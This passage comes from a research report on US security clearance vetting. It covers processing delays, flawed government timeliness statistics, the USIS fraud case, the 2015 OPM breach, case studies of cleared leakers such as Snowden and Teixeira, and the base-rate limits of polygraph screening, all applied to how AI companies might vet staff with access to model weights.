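| End to end, whole government, high-risk | 148 | Fastest 90 percent, March quarter of 2026 |
| End to end, contractors' employees, Top Secret | 243 | All cases, reported in September 2026 |

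Contractors' employees are the group that most resembles AI company staff. ClearanceJobs breaks their 243 days into 20 for initiation (the paperwork before an investigation starts), 97 for the investigation and 126 for adjudication. A Secret clearance took 197 days, of which adjudication took 117. Adjudication costs a few hundred dollars but accounts for more than half the wait. Faster investigations won't help these applicants much if their files then wait for adjudication. Industry representatives had already asked DCSA in March why adjudication was taking longer, according to minutes published by NISPPAC (2026), a government and industry committee on contractor security.

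Contractors should expect to wait seven to eight months, according to figures published by ClearanceJobs. *How Long Does It Take to Process a Security Clearance?* (2025) gave totals of 239 to 249 days. *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance?* (2026) reported 227 days for Top Secret in the first quarter of fiscal 2026, excluding the slowest tenth of cases. These figures do not show that the wait for contractors has grown.

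Some people can start much sooner. In the June quarter, agencies that reported data took an average of 24 days to make the preliminary decision that lets people in high-risk jobs start early. Someone who already holds a clearance can move to another part of the Defense Department in about two days. An employer in a hurry would do well to hire people who already hold clearances, although many other employers want them too.

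Even government agencies struggle with the wait for clearances. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says* that about 250 people the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency wanted to hire had yet to receive a clearance. The agency was trying to rebuild its workforce after cuts the year before.

### Errors in the government's figures

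Older figures for waiting times are too low. GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025) examined data that seven agencies had reported to ODNI for one quarter of fiscal 2024. It found that 36 of 42 timeliness statistics (86 percent) were inaccurate, 14 of them by at least 20 percent.

Most of the errors came from how DCSA applied the "fastest 90 percent" rule. It should have removed the 10 percent of cases with the longest total times, then used the remaining cases to calculate the average for every phase. But it also removed the slowest 10 percent within each phase. For example, if an agency took two months to send off an applicant's paperwork, but the investigation and adjudication went quickly enough that the total time was unremarkable, those two months should have counted in the average for initiation. DCSA's method left them out.

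Every phase therefore looked faster than it was. The General Services Administration's average time for initiation appeared to be 28 days but was actually 36. The Defense Department received credit for meeting a target for contractors that it had missed. The error affected 95 percent of clearances across the government from fiscal 2020 to 2024. ODNI officials told GAO that the figures had gone into the council's public reports. DCSA says it corrected the method from the start of fiscal 2025.

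Because the earlier figures were too low, investigations may have sped up by more than the published numbers suggest. But GAO could check only whether the statistics matched agencies' case files, not whether the files were right. The official timings also left out the time applicants spent filling in the form, usually three to ten days, and correcting it. ODNI planned to start counting that time in fiscal 2026.

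GAO also found that ODNI used the data to judge progress toward only one goal, timeliness, and did not use it to judge the quality of investigations. The timeliness figures were often wrong.

### What happened when speed paid better than quality

The danger of rewarding speed became clear with USIS, once the largest private company doing background investigations for the government. The Office of Personnel Management, which ran the programme before DCSA, paid USIS for the cases it delivered. The contract required USIS staff to check each investigation for missing interviews or unanswered questions before submitting it.

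A USIS manager, Blake Percival, sued the company in 2011 under a law that lets private citizens bring fraud claims on the government's behalf. The Justice Department joined the case and alleged in 2014 that USIS had skipped reviews on at least 665,000 investigations between 2008 and 2012, about 40 percent of its total. Employees called the practice "dumping". According to the complaint, they used software to release cases in bulk as complete, especially when the company needed to meet revenue targets.

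USIS and its parent company settled in 2015 by giving up at least $30 million that they said the government owed them. No court ruled on whether they were liable. Some of the 665,000 investigations in the allegation may have been sound, since an investigator can do careful work that nobody reviews. But the government had paid for quality reviews and did not notice for years that they were often missing. USIS had also carried out Edward Snowden's 2011 reinvestigation.

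An AI company that hired an outside firm to vet its staff could make the same mistake. The company could easily count finished reports, but it would have to reread files or repeat some interviews to find out whether the work was thorough.

### Why the backlog rose and fell

The Office of Personnel Management ended its contracts with USIS in 2014 and lost a large part of its investigative workforce. The backlog of unfinished cases grew from about 190,000 that summer to a peak of about 725,000 in 2018. The first phase of that year's vetting overhaul focused on clearing the backlog, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Transition Report* (2025).

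By February 2020, the investigation backlog had fallen to 200,000. ClearanceJobs' *How Much Does a Security Clearance Cost?* (2020) partly credits continuous evaluation, which uses automated checks and let agencies postpone many reinvestigations. The backlog therefore fell partly because agencies ordered fewer investigations, which is a real saving only if the automated checks are a good substitute.

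The backlog then grew again, reaching 259,000 cases in the last quarter of fiscal 2024. This figure is not quite comparable with the 2018 peak, because since 2022 the council has counted only first-time investigations. Investigations were taking longer throughout fiscal 2024, so DCSA was finishing cases too slowly to keep up with demand. DCSA also cut its prices that year to return spare cash. It had evidently built up money faster than the capacity to investigate, though the price cut didn't necessarily cause the backlog.

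The backlog fell sharply in 2025. ClearanceJobs' *DCSA's Identity Crisis* (2026) put it at about 100,000 in January 2026, 65 percent lower than before. The Performance Accountability Council's *FY26 Q1 Personnel Vetting QPR* (2026) credits changes DCSA made to its operations. Cuts to the federal workforce in 2025 may also have helped, since an agency that hires fewer people orders fewer investigations.

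DCSA expected the number of pending investigations to fall below 100,000 by the autumn, but it rose to 121,000 in the June quarter. The council's supplement gives a higher figure for the same quarter, more than 152,000. The two documents may differ in how they count follow-up investigations prompted by continuous vetting. The council attributes part of the increase to these follow-up investigations, which tripled during the quarter, and also cites a surge in requests from the military and other agencies.

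Continuous vetting removed the scheduled reinvestigations that once filled the queue, but the staff who investigate new applicants must now also handle every alert that needs an investigator. An AI company that monitored its employees would also need people to follow up on alerts, and it could not predict when they would be busy.

### The 2015 theft and the new computer system

In the 2015 breach of the Office of Personnel Management, intruders stole background investigation records on 21.5 million people. About 19.7 million of them had applied for an investigation, and most of the others were applicants' spouses or partners. The intruders also took about 5.6 million sets of fingerprints, which, unlike passwords, can't be changed. Czyz's higher total of more than 22 million includes a related theft of personnel records.

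US officials suspected China of stealing the files. A foreign intelligence service could use them to learn who had debts, relatives abroad or past treatment for drinking, and then choose whom to approach. In 2022 the government and a contractor agreed to pay $63 million to settle victims' claims, but the settlement could not make the information secret again. An AI company that kept such files on its staff could limit the danger by recording each decision and destroying most of the evidence behind it, though it would then have less evidence to review if doubts about someone arose later.

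The theft led the Defense Department to start work in 2016 on the National Background Investigation Services (NBIS), a new computer system for vetting, which it expected to finish in 2019. DCSA took over the project in 2020, missed further deadlines and paused development in early 2024. According to Defense One (2025), the department approved a new three-year plan in November 2024. Engineers are now modernising the old software instead of building a replacement from scratch, and the department hopes to finish in fiscal 2027.

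Czyz told Congress that the department had spent $2.4 billion by the end of fiscal 2024, about $1.1 billion of it on NBIS and the rest on keeping the old systems running. The department expects to spend another $2.2 billion through fiscal 2031. GAO considers that estimate reliable but still does not trust the schedule. The older systems remain on the Office of Personnel Management's network, a decade after the theft that prompted the plan to replace them.

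Customers do not pay for NBIS development, so a Tier 5 investigation costs taxpayers more than its $5,890 price. Spread over seven years and about two million investigations a year, the remaining $2.2 billion in development costs is about $157 per investigation. That would add about 3% to the price of a Top Secret investigation and about a third to the price of a Secret one. A private company would not need a system for millions of people, but it would have to spread the cost of a secure system over far fewer people.

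### Delays in British vetting

Britain's closest equivalent to a Tier 5 investigation is Developed Vetting, which people need for frequent, unsupervised access to Top Secret material. A vetting officer interviews the applicant at length about family, money, health and private life, and speaks to referees. United Kingdom Security Vetting, the government's central vetting service, conducts most of these investigations and, like DCSA, charges the departments that request them.

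Britain's vetting service has had similar delays. The National Audit Office, which examines government spending, reported in January 2023 that the service had been missing its targets for Developed Vetting and that delays could stop departments from filling sensitive posts. Britain vets far fewer people than the United States, so size alone cannot explain the American delays. Both countries rely on trained people to conduct long interviews and judge the answers, and neither can quickly find more trained people when demand rises.

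## How did cleared insiders such as Snowden and Teixeira leak secrets?

Edward Snowden and Jack Teixeira both passed the investigation for a Top Secret clearance, then copied secrets for months while colleagues noticed odd behaviour. Neither held a senior post, but both looked after computer systems, which gave them access to far more material than their jobs required them to read. Official inquiries describe the two cases in enough detail to compare what vetting officials knew or missed, what access each man had beyond what his job required, what warnings came after the clearance, and what changed afterwards. Less is publicly known about other leakers, including several whose cases reached court in 2026.

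### Edward Snowden

Snowden took documents from the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, while working for a contractor at its Hawaii site. Newspapers began publishing them in June 2013. The House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures* (2016) is the fullest official account, though censors blacked out much of the public version. Prosecutors have charged Snowden, but he has lived in Russia since 2013 and has never stood trial.

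Snowden was first put forward for a Top Secret clearance in 2005, for a job at the reception desk of a university research centre. Investigators found nothing unfavourable except that a woman who knew him advised against giving him access to classified information. He passed a polygraph and got the job, and in 2006 the CIA hired him as a computer technician. He did badly there. A supervisor recorded six counselling sessions about his behaviour between October 2007 and April 2008. He also tampered with the agency's performance review software, although he has said he was showing his managers a security flaw.

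The NSA learned none of this. In March 2009 a contractor wanted to hire Snowden for NSA work, so the agency's security staff looked him up in a database that intelligence agencies share. They found nothing against him and approved him on 7 April. About three weeks after that check, an unfavourable entry appeared in his record, but the database did not alert the NSA. The entry's wording is redacted in the published review, but it was serious enough that in 2010 the CIA refused to let Snowden work with its information. His employer, Dell, moved him to a job that needed no clearance. By early 2012 he was back on NSA systems.

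Snowden's reinvestigation should have combined what the two agencies knew about him. USIS, the contractor later accused of skipping quality reviews, finished it in May 2011 and reported nothing unfavourable. After the leaks, the government's counterintelligence office reviewed the file and called the work "incomplete". The investigators had not tried to confirm that Snowden had worked at the CIA or to speak to his supervisors there. They had not independently checked his account of a past security violation. Their only character references were his mother and his girlfriend, the two people he had listed.

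A thorough reinvestigation might still have cleared Snowden. Quarrels with managers are common, and the House Intelligence Committee admitted it was unclear whether the NSA would have acted differently in 2009 if it had known about the entry. But an adjudicator could at least have weighed the CIA's opinion of him.

Snowden's access went well beyond his duties. He was a systems administrator whose work included moving large numbers of files, so his copying did not stand out to automated monitoring. According to the committee, he searched colleagues' private storage and persuaded several of them to share their login details. One of those colleagues later lost their clearance and resigned. Snowden has denied stealing passwords or tricking his co-workers. In March 2013 he moved to a job at another contractor, Booz Allen Hamilton, that gave him still more access.

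People around Snowden noticed several possible warning signs. One colleague remembered him trying to get information about the Iraq war that had nothing to do with his job, and another heard him defend Chelsea Manning, who had leaked Army files three years earlier. Before the move to Hawaii, he passed a polygraph on his second attempt, after an inconclusive first one. In June 2012 a manager reprimanded him for copying a senior official into an angry email exchange. That year a fellow administrator saw that he was storing far more data than most employees and asked why, and Snowden gave an explanation that fitted his job. None of these things proves much by itself, and nobody knew about all of them.

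Snowden began copying files in bulk on 12 July 2012 and flew to Hong Kong the following May, after telling his supervisor that he needed medical leave. Booz Allen, his employer, started looking for him on 3 June, when he failed to return. It told NSA security two days later, on the day the first article about the leaks appeared.

After Snowden's leaks, the NSA drew up a list of security improvements that included fewer privileged users and a two-person rule for moving data onto portable storage. The committee thought that relatively simple steps like these would have greatly reduced what Snowden could take, or stopped him. Yet a year after the leaks the NSA had not finished many of the improvements, and four remained unfinished in August 2016. That month the Defense Department's inspector general found that the NSA had not effectively reduced the number of people with privileged access. Congress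 told intelligence agencies to list warnings in the shared database as close to real time as possible, and to move toward continuous evaluation.

### The dispute over the House review

The House Intelligence Committee unanimously adopted its review of Snowden. Its announcement, *Intelligence Committee Approves Snowden Report* (2016), called him a disgruntled employee rather than the principled whistleblower he claimed to be. The Intercept's *Newly Declassified House Intel Report on Snowden Is Rifled With Obvious Falsehoods* (2016) reported that Snowden and other critics vehemently denied the findings.

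The critics have some grounds for complaint. To avoid interfering with a future trial, the committee's staff did not interview Snowden or his colleagues and supervisors at the NSA. They spoke instead to officials who had read reports of interviews with those people. The review says he lied about having the equivalent of a high school diploma, but one of its footnotes mentions an associate who claims to have seen official records showing that he earned one in 2004.

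The evidence about motive is mixed too. Snowden has said that his breaking point came in March 2013, when the director of national intelligence testified to Congress. The committee replied that he had begun copying files eight months earlier, within weeks of his reprimand. That timing weakens his account, but it doesn't prove that he acted out of spite. The review says no co-worker recalled him questioning the legality or morality of American intelligence work, but elsewhere it describes a co-worker from before his time in Hawaii who remembered him saying that the government had gone too far with surveillance. Snowden could have had both a principle and a grudge, and an investigator who talked to that colleague in 2011 would have had reason to ask about either.

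### Jack Teixeira

Teixeira was an airman in the Massachusetts Air National Guard who maintained computer networks for an intelligence unit on Cape Cod. From 2022 until April 2023 he shared classified information, much of it about the war in Ukraine, with people he knew on Discord, a chat platform popular with video game players. Some of them passed it on. The FBI arrested Teixeira, then 21, that month, a week after the leak became news.

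According to prosecutors' court filings, Teixeira's high school suspended him in March 2018, well before he held a clearance, after a classmate heard him talk about Molotov cocktails, guns at the school and racial threats. Local police then refused him a firearms card because of those remarks. They later approved an application in which he cited his position of trust with the government as a reason he could be trusted with a gun.

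The investigators probably knew all this. Teixeira's lawyers told the court that the Air National Guard had known about the school incident both when he enlisted and when he received his Top Secret clearance in 2021. An adjudicator could have put the remarks down to his age, as the guidelines allow. In a December 2023 report on Teixeira's unit, the Air Force Inspector General found that the clearance process had identified possible concerns about him but that nobody had told the unit, which might otherwise have reacted faster when he began to misbehave.

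Teixeira needed a Top Secret clearance because he maintained a network that carried Top Secret material. He did not need to read that material, but he could, and in his guilty plea he admitted to looking up hundreds of classified documents unrelated to his job. His unit also invited technicians to intelligence briefings so that they would understand the purpose of their work. The Inspector General found that this exposed them to more than they needed to know and left people unsure when to challenge a colleague's curiosity. Very few people worked night shifts, and nobody monitored what they printed.

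Teixeira's superiors had several chances to stop him. In September 2022 a sergeant saw him take notes on classified intelligence and put them in his pocket. In October, after he asked unusually detailed questions at a briefing, supervisors told him to stop looking into intelligence material. In January 2023 another sergeant caught him reading it again. CBS News, in *Air Force watchdog finds alleged Pentagon leaker Jack Teixeira's unit "failed"*, counted at least four incidents that members of the unit didn't respond to properly. His supervisors did not know that he was posting secrets online.

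The Inspector General found that a few people knew more than the rest about Teixeira's conduct and deliberately kept it from security officials, partly because they feared an overreaction. Had any of them spoken up, officials would probably have restricted his access. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *USAF Report Faults Lax Security Culture in Unit of Airman* quotes the Inspector General's estimate that this would have shortened the leak by several months. Teixeira's colleagues did write memos and warn him, but they treated a security problem as a matter of discipline and kept it within the unit, where the strongest response was to warn him again.

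Teixeira pleaded guilty to six charges in March 2024, and a federal judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison that November. The Air National Guard disciplined 15 people, from sergeants to colonels, according to MPR News' *The Air National Guard disciplines 15 members* (2023). It removed the wing's commander and gave the intelligence group's work to other units. The Air Force also changed how it controls access to its data, according to MeriTalk's *Air Force Details Data Access Reforms in Discord Leak Report*. The Defense Department did its own review and ordered closer control of Top Secret material and the rooms where people handle it.

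### Other leakers since 2010

Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, gave hundreds of thousands of military reports and diplomatic cables to WikiLeaks, a website that publishes secret documents, in 2010. Her work required access to intelligence on Iraq, but the same network held about 250,000 cables from American embassies around the world. After the attacks of September 2001, agencies had opened such collections to more staff so that analysts would not miss connections. Manning's supervisor had written memos about her emotional state but did not send them to the officers who could have suspended her access. A military court sentenced her to 35 years in prison, and President Obama commuted the sentence in 2017. In 2011, before either Snowden or Teixeira leaked, Obama had ordered every agency with classified networks to set up an insider-threat programme to look for people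 like them.

Harold Martin took secret material home for about 20 years while working for a series of contractors, the last of them at the NSA. The FBI found it in his house and car in 2016. Prosecutors never showed that he gave any of it to anyone, and his lawyers called him a compulsive hoarder. He received nine years in prison. The *New York Times* reported that he had kept his clearance despite a drunk-driving arrest and unpaid taxes. Investigators had cleared Martin repeatedly. A character check, however deep, could not have revealed the material in his garden shed and car, but bag searches at the exit might have caught him taking it.

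Joshua Schulte, who wrote hacking software for the CIA, had a long feud with a colleague and with managers who he thought had sided with the colleague. Managers noticed his anger and removed some of his administrator rights, but he kept enough access to copy a large collection of the agency's hacking tools in 2016. WikiLeaks published material from the collection in March 2017. In 2024, a court sentenced him to 40 years in prison for the leak and for possessing child sexual abuse images.

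The CIA's task force on the loss blamed the agency's security practices more than its vetting. Staff shared administrator passwords, and the agency did not keep its most sensitive tools in separate compartments or monitor what users did on that network. The task force could say only that Schulte had taken between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes. The upper figure is larger than the file for many AI models. The task force also said that if a foreign state had received the tools and kept quiet about it, the CIA might never have learned of the loss.

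Asif Rahman had worked for the CIA since 2016 and held a Top Secret clearance. In October 2024 he leaked documents about Israel's preparations to strike Iran, and they soon appeared on the messaging service Telegram. He had been taking documents home since that spring. The FBI arrested him within about a month, and he received a 37-month sentence in 2025. No public evidence suggests that his original investigation was poor. Like Teixeira, he was able to print secrets and walk out with them.

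Nathan Laatsch was a computer specialist in the Defense Intelligence Agency's Insider Threat Division, which is meant to help catch leakers. In 2025 he offered secrets to a foreign government, which ClearanceJobs, relying on the *Washington Post*, identified as Germany. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Intelligence agency employee pleads guilty to trying to share classified info* that Laatsch did so because he was unhappy with the Trump administration. After the FBI received a tip, an agent posed as a foreign official and arranged for Laatsch to leave material at an agreed spot. Cullum (2026) reported in *Alexandria man pleads guilty to providing classified information to a foreign government* that Laatsch pleaded guilty on 26 August 2026. He faces sentencing in January 2027.

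Laatsch's job gave him a good idea of what monitoring looks for. The staff who monitor an AI company's engineers would have the same knowledge, so someone else has to monitor those staff.

### Cases that reached court in 2026

Abraham Lemma, a contractor who ran computer systems at the State Department and other agencies, pleaded guilty in November to spying for Ethiopia. The Justice Department's *Former U.S. Government Contractor Pleads Guilty to Spying for Ethiopia* (2026) describes how he passed on dozens of documents, notes and photographs between 2021 and his arrest in August 2023. He held a Top Secret clearance and used his administrator's access to remove the material. Much of it concerned an armed conflict in Ethiopia, and the Justice Department said he hoped officials there would use it to find and kill paramilitary fighters. He agreed to a sentence of between 10 and almost 22 years.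 The State Department quickly discovered him through a security review it began because of Teixeira's leak.

Ian Brinksman, who worked for a CIA contractor, was arrested by the FBI in October and has been charged but not convicted. Prosecutors accuse him of going "far outside his own duties" to obtain secrets for a romantic partner who published them, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Government Contractor Arrested for Allegedly Leaking National Defense Information* (2026). He held a Top Secret clearance with access to compartmented material. Gosztola (2026), in *DOJ Accuses CIA Contractor Of Leaking To Anti-Imperialist Substack*, identified the recipient as Aida Chavez, a journalist who had covered Israel and the war on Iran. The FBI says Brinksman opened at least five reports in a classified CIA database, and the articles it cites appeared between March and October. If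 the accusation is true, the database did not enforce the CIA's need-to-know rule.

In another case, Army sergeant Jian Zhao pleaded guilty in November to conspiring to pass defence information to people connected to China (U.S. Department of Justice, *Active-Duty U.S. Army Sergeant Pleads Guilty in Conspiracy*, 2026).

Peter Williams's crime is closer to the theft of an AI company's property. He was general manager of an American defence contractor and sold parts of its hacking tools to a Russian broker. A judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison and ordered him to give up $1.3 million, a house and luxury goods, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. He was convicted of stealing trade secrets, so the case is weak evidence about clearances, but it shows that a well-paid senior manager may sell valuable software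 if the offer is large enough.

### Which safeguards failed

The table sorts the convicted leakers and Snowden by the safeguard whose failure seems to have mattered most. It also includes Jareh Dalke, who worked at the NSA for less than a month in 2022 and then tried to sell secrets to an FBI employee he believed was a Russian agent.

| Person | Clearest failure | Also failed |
|---|---|---|
| Dalke | First investigation | Limits on access |
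| Snowden | Later monitoring, including the 2011 reinvestigation | Limits on access |
| Martin | Later monitoring | Limits on access |
| Lemma | Later monitoring | Limits on access |
| Laatsch | Later monitoring | Limits on access |
| Teixeira | Reporting by colleagues | Limits on access |
| Manning | Reporting by a supervisor | Limits on access |
| Schulte | Limits on access | Later monitoring |
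| Rahman | Limits on access | Later monitoring |

These placements are judgements, and some cases could go in other rows. Someone who thinks Teixeira's threats at school should have ruled him out would move him to the first row. Laatsch's agency might fairly answer that he needed access to the material he offered, and that the FBI caught him within about three months.

Dalke is the best example of a failed first investigation, though even his case is arguable. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former NSA Employee Pleads Guilty to Attempted Espionage* dates his employment from 6 June to 1 July 2022. He told someone he believed was Russian that he owed $237,000, and he had filed for bankruptcy in 2017, which is the kind of history a credit check finds. However, many bankrupt people are trustworthy, and an adjudicator who refused them all would turn away far more good employees than spies. His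 case also shows that a new employee can take secrets within weeks, so an AI company could not rely on getting to know its staff over several years before one of them took something.

Limits on access failed in every row. That is partly true by definition, since nobody can leak what they can't reach, but in most cases the person reached material that the job did not require or took it out of a place that was supposed to keep it in. Seven of the nine (Dalke, Snowden, Teixeira, Martin, Schulte, Lemma and Laatsch) did technical work on computers and networks. A clearance system built around officials who read and write secrets fits such people badly, because need-to-know is hard to apply to someone who has to maintain the systems that store all the secrets. The same is true of engineers who run the servers that hold model weights.

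Today's continuous vetting would have helped in only some of these cases. A search of court and credit records could have raised alerts about Martin's arrest or Dalke's debts. But Snowden had no known debts or arrests, Manning's distress was recorded in her supervisor's memos, and the most important warnings about Teixeira never left his unit. Monitoring work computers would have been more useful, provided someone followed up. A colleague noticed how much data Snowden was storing, but Snowden gave a plausible answer and the matter went no further.

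The government found out about Snowden, Teixeira, Schulte and Rahman because secrets appeared where the public could read them. Lemma, who gave secrets privately to a foreign state, went on for about two years, and older spies such as Aldrich Ames and Ana Montes also kept quiet and lasted for years. Any list of known leakers and spies therefore over-represents people who wanted readers. It also leaves out everyone whom a clearance investigation rejected or deterred, so these cases can show how vetting fails but not how often it works.

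### Why they did it

Manning told the court that she wanted to start a public debate about American wars and foreign policy, and Snowden says much the same about surveillance. Teixeira was showing off to friends, although his lawyers said he wanted to educate them about world events. Schulte wanted revenge on his employer. Dalke and Williams wanted money, while Lemma took a side in another country's war. Laatsch objected to his own government's politics but went to a foreign state rather than a newspaper, so his motive is hard to classify as either conscience or grievance.

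Record checks can find debts and some foreign ties, and personnel files often show that an employee is angry. A wish to impress friends online is much harder to find, because no investigator would have thought to interview the people Teixeira was trying to impress. Political conviction is even harder for a democratic government to use as evidence, since most people who object to a policy never leak anything and are entitled to their opinion.

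Some people think some of these leaks served the public. Snowden's documents revealed that the NSA was collecting records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. In 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the law did not authorise this, and Congress ended the programme a few weeks later. Eric Holder, whose Justice Department had charged Snowden, said in 2016 that Snowden had "performed a public service" by starting the debate about surveillance, though Holder also thought Snowden had broken the law and should be punished. Manning's leak included a video of an American helicopter attack in Baghdad that killed two Reuters employees. Reuters had asked the military for the video but did not get it.

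The case against Snowden and Manning rests on everything else they took. The House Intelligence Committee said Snowden took about 1.5 million documents, a total his supporters dispute, and that the vast majority had nothing to do with Americans' privacy. It blamed the leak for lost intelligence and for costs that would eventually reach billions of dollars. By August 2016 the press had published or mentioned less than 0.1 percent of the documents. That could mean the journalists were careful, as their defenders say, that Snowden took vastly more than his cause required, or both. Manning exposed the names of people who had helped American forces, although the general who led the Pentagon's review of the damage could not point to anyone killed as a direct result.

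Snowden and the committee also disagree about whether he had an alternative to leaking. The committee said he could have complained confidentially to an inspector general or to Congress, and it found no record that he did. Snowden has said that he raised concerns inside the NSA and that contractors lacked real protection from retaliation. The committee conceded that the main whistleblower law for intelligence staff did not explicitly forbid reprisals, but argued that Defense Department rules covered him. An employer that wants to prevent leaks motivated by conscience needs a complaints channel that sceptical employees trust, which a background investigation cannot provide.

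## How well does vetting predict who will leak?

Very few of the people the US government has cleared are known to have leaked or spied, which makes the next leaker hard to identify in advance. When a trait has a low base rate, meaning that few people in the population have it, even an accurate test flags many more innocent people than guilty ones. This problem affects every kind of vetting, from polygraph examinations to software that looks for unusual downloads.

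### What happens when spies are rare

The best-known worked example is in *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review by a committee of the US National Research Council. The committee imagined 10,000 government employees, ten of them spies, who all take a polygraph test with an "accuracy index" of 0.90. On this index, guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect test would score 1. At 0.90, a randomly chosen spy would look more suspicious than a randomly chosen loyal employee nine times out of ten.

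Examiners must also decide how suspicious a result has to be before someone fails. The committee worked out what would happen at two settings:

| | Set to catch most spies | Set to limit false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 | 2 |
| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Loyal employees who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |

The first setting catches 80 percent of the spies and wrongly fails 16 percent of the loyal employees. With ten spies and 9,990 loyal employees, 1,606 people fail, and only eight of them are spies. An employer that dismissed everyone who failed would lose about 200 loyal people for each spy it removed.

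The second setting fails only 41 people, of whom two, or about one in 20, are spies. The other eight spies keep their access. Passing the test barely changes the chance that an employee is a spy, which falls from 0.10 percent to 0.08 percent. This setting classifies more than 99.5 percent of people correctly, but passing everyone without testing them would be correct 99.9 percent of the time.

Suppose one person in 1,000 is a spy, and an AI company gives the same test to 300 employees with access to its weights. Probably none of the 300 would be spies, but about 48 would fail the test at the first setting.

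Doctors who screen for rare diseases usually follow a positive result with a more accurate test, but the National Research Council found no such test to follow the polygraph. It recommended that agencies, if they used the polygraph for screening at all, treat a failed test only as a reason to investigate further. At DCSA's current price of $5,890 for a Tier 5 investigation, investigating all 1,606 people would cost about $9.5 million, or $1.2 million for each of the eight spies. A government might gladly pay that, but many of these employees would already have passed a Tier 5 investigation, and a second one might not distinguish the spies from everyone else either.

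### Evidence on the polygraph

The committee's example assumed a more accurate polygraph than the evidence supports. The median accuracy index was 0.86 in the laboratory results that the National Research Council reviewed, and the committee thought accuracy in real screening was almost certainly lower. All 57 studies behind its estimates tested people about a specific incident, usually a mock crime. People know whether they took a particular file home yesterday, but an honest person asked in screening whether they have ever revealed a secret to an unauthorised person must think back over a whole career and may not be sure.

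The committee also worried about countermeasures, mental or physical tricks that change what the machine records. A foreign intelligence service can teach them to its agents, so the test may work worst on the most dangerous people. The committee concluded that the polygraph was too inaccurate for federal agencies to rely on when screening employees.

In 2006 the Department of Energy stopped using polygraphs to screen people unless it had a specific cause, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*. Several intelligence agencies still screen people without one. Iacono and Ben-Shakhar reviewed newer polygraph research in 2019 and found that the quality of the research had changed little and that the committee's conclusions still stood. Some polygraph researchers rate the test more highly for criminal inquiries, which are easier because the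 examiner can ask about a known event.

Two of the most damaging American spies passed polygraphs while they were spying. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, began selling secrets to the Soviet Union in April 1985 and passed polygraphs in 1986 and 1991. The FBI arrested him in 1994. Ana Montes, the Defense Intelligence Agency's leading analyst on Cuba, passed a polygraph in 1994, about nine years after she began working for Cuban intelligence. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) says her trainers gave her practice polygraphs during a secret trip to Cuba in 1985, though nobody can be sure that the practice was the reason she passed.

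We can't infer from these cases how often the polygraph fails, because a spy it exposes early may do little damage and never become famous. It has also helped catch spies, including Harold Nicholson, another CIA officer, whose poor result on a routine examination in 1995 helped lead investigators to his work for Russia.

A passed polygraph can also make people too confident. The committee warned that faith in the test could lead agencies to relax other safeguards. Warnings about Montes went unheeded, whether or not her polygraph was to blame. Her colleagues noticed her scorn for American policy toward Cuba. *Changes in Espionage by Americans* (Herbig, 2008) reports that people repeatedly raised doubts about her attitudes, but that security officials looked into them and decided in her favour each time.

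### How many spies had clearances

Herbig's two studies come from the Defense Personnel and Security Research Center (PERSEREC), which the Defense Department set up in 1986 after a series of spy scandals. The 2017 study covers 209 Americans who began spying, or tried to, between 1947 and 2015. Most had been convicted, and the others include people who fled or died before trial and people who escaped prosecution despite clear evidence. Herbig relied mainly on press reports, court records and books.

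When they began, 138 of the 209 held a security clearance, 62 did not, and Herbig could not determine the status of the other nine. At least 66% had therefore passed some form of vetting, though investigations were shallower in the early decades than they are now.

Of the 62 spies without clearances, 21 had an accomplice, often a spouse or friend, who had access to secrets, and ten relied on their memory of secrets they had seen in an earlier job. Sixteen passed on only unclassified information. The share of spies without a clearance grew from 18 percent of those who started before 1980 to 43 percent of those who started in 1990 or later. An AI company that vetted every engineer would still face some risk from the people close to them.

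### When they turned

Few known spies seem to have taken a job in order to steal secrets. *The Resource Exfiltration Project* (Jaros, Rhyner and colleagues, 2019), another PERSEREC study, examined 83 people convicted of taking Defense Department material without permission. Nine had sought out or stayed in a particular job to take material. The study found no evidence of such a plan in the other 74 cases.

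Public records may miss some plans made before joining, but *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) also suggests that most known insiders who harmed their organisations turned against them after joining. Montes was an exception, because Cuban intelligence recruited her while she was a graduate student and suggested that she look for a job with better access to secrets.

Many of those who turned later had a grievance or a crisis first. In the study by Jaros and colleagues, 20 of the 83 had suffered a setback at work, such as a demotion or the loss of a clearance, that contributed to their decision. Eight had trouble in a marriage or relationship. In 2008 Herbig found that 57 of the 173 spies then in the database (33 percent) had a personal crisis in the six to eight months before they began spying. Press accounts often leave out people's private lives, so the true share may be higher.

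But Herbig counted moving house and falling in love as crises, along with divorce and bereavement, and many loyal employees go through at least one of these in any eight-month period. Herbig compared spies from different decades with one another, not with loyal colleagues, so the 33 percent figure does not measure how much a crisis adds to the risk.

A check at entry cannot detect a motive that develops after someone is hired. If an engineer comes to hate the company after losing a promotion in 2031, no interview in 2026 can uncover that grievance. Even an investigator who could read applicants' minds would have found a plan to steal in at most nine of the 83 cases. A check at entry can do somewhat better than that, because it also looks for traits such as dishonesty that may make someone more likely to turn later. But predicting how a person will behave years from now is much harder than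 uncovering an existing plan.

Spies have also tended to start later in life. About half of those who began in 1990 or later were at least 40, compared with about a quarter of those who began earlier. Wood and Wiskoff had already warned in *Americans Who Spied Against Their Country Since World War II* (1992) that people who had held trusted positions for years were a greater danger than young recruits. They complained that the government still spent most of its effort on the first check. Continuous vetting partly answers that complaint.

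Managers at an AI company may notice when an employee becomes bitter, but they would be much less likely to hear that an outside researcher, two years after receiving the weights, had run short of money or come to resent the company.

### Why risk factors predict so little

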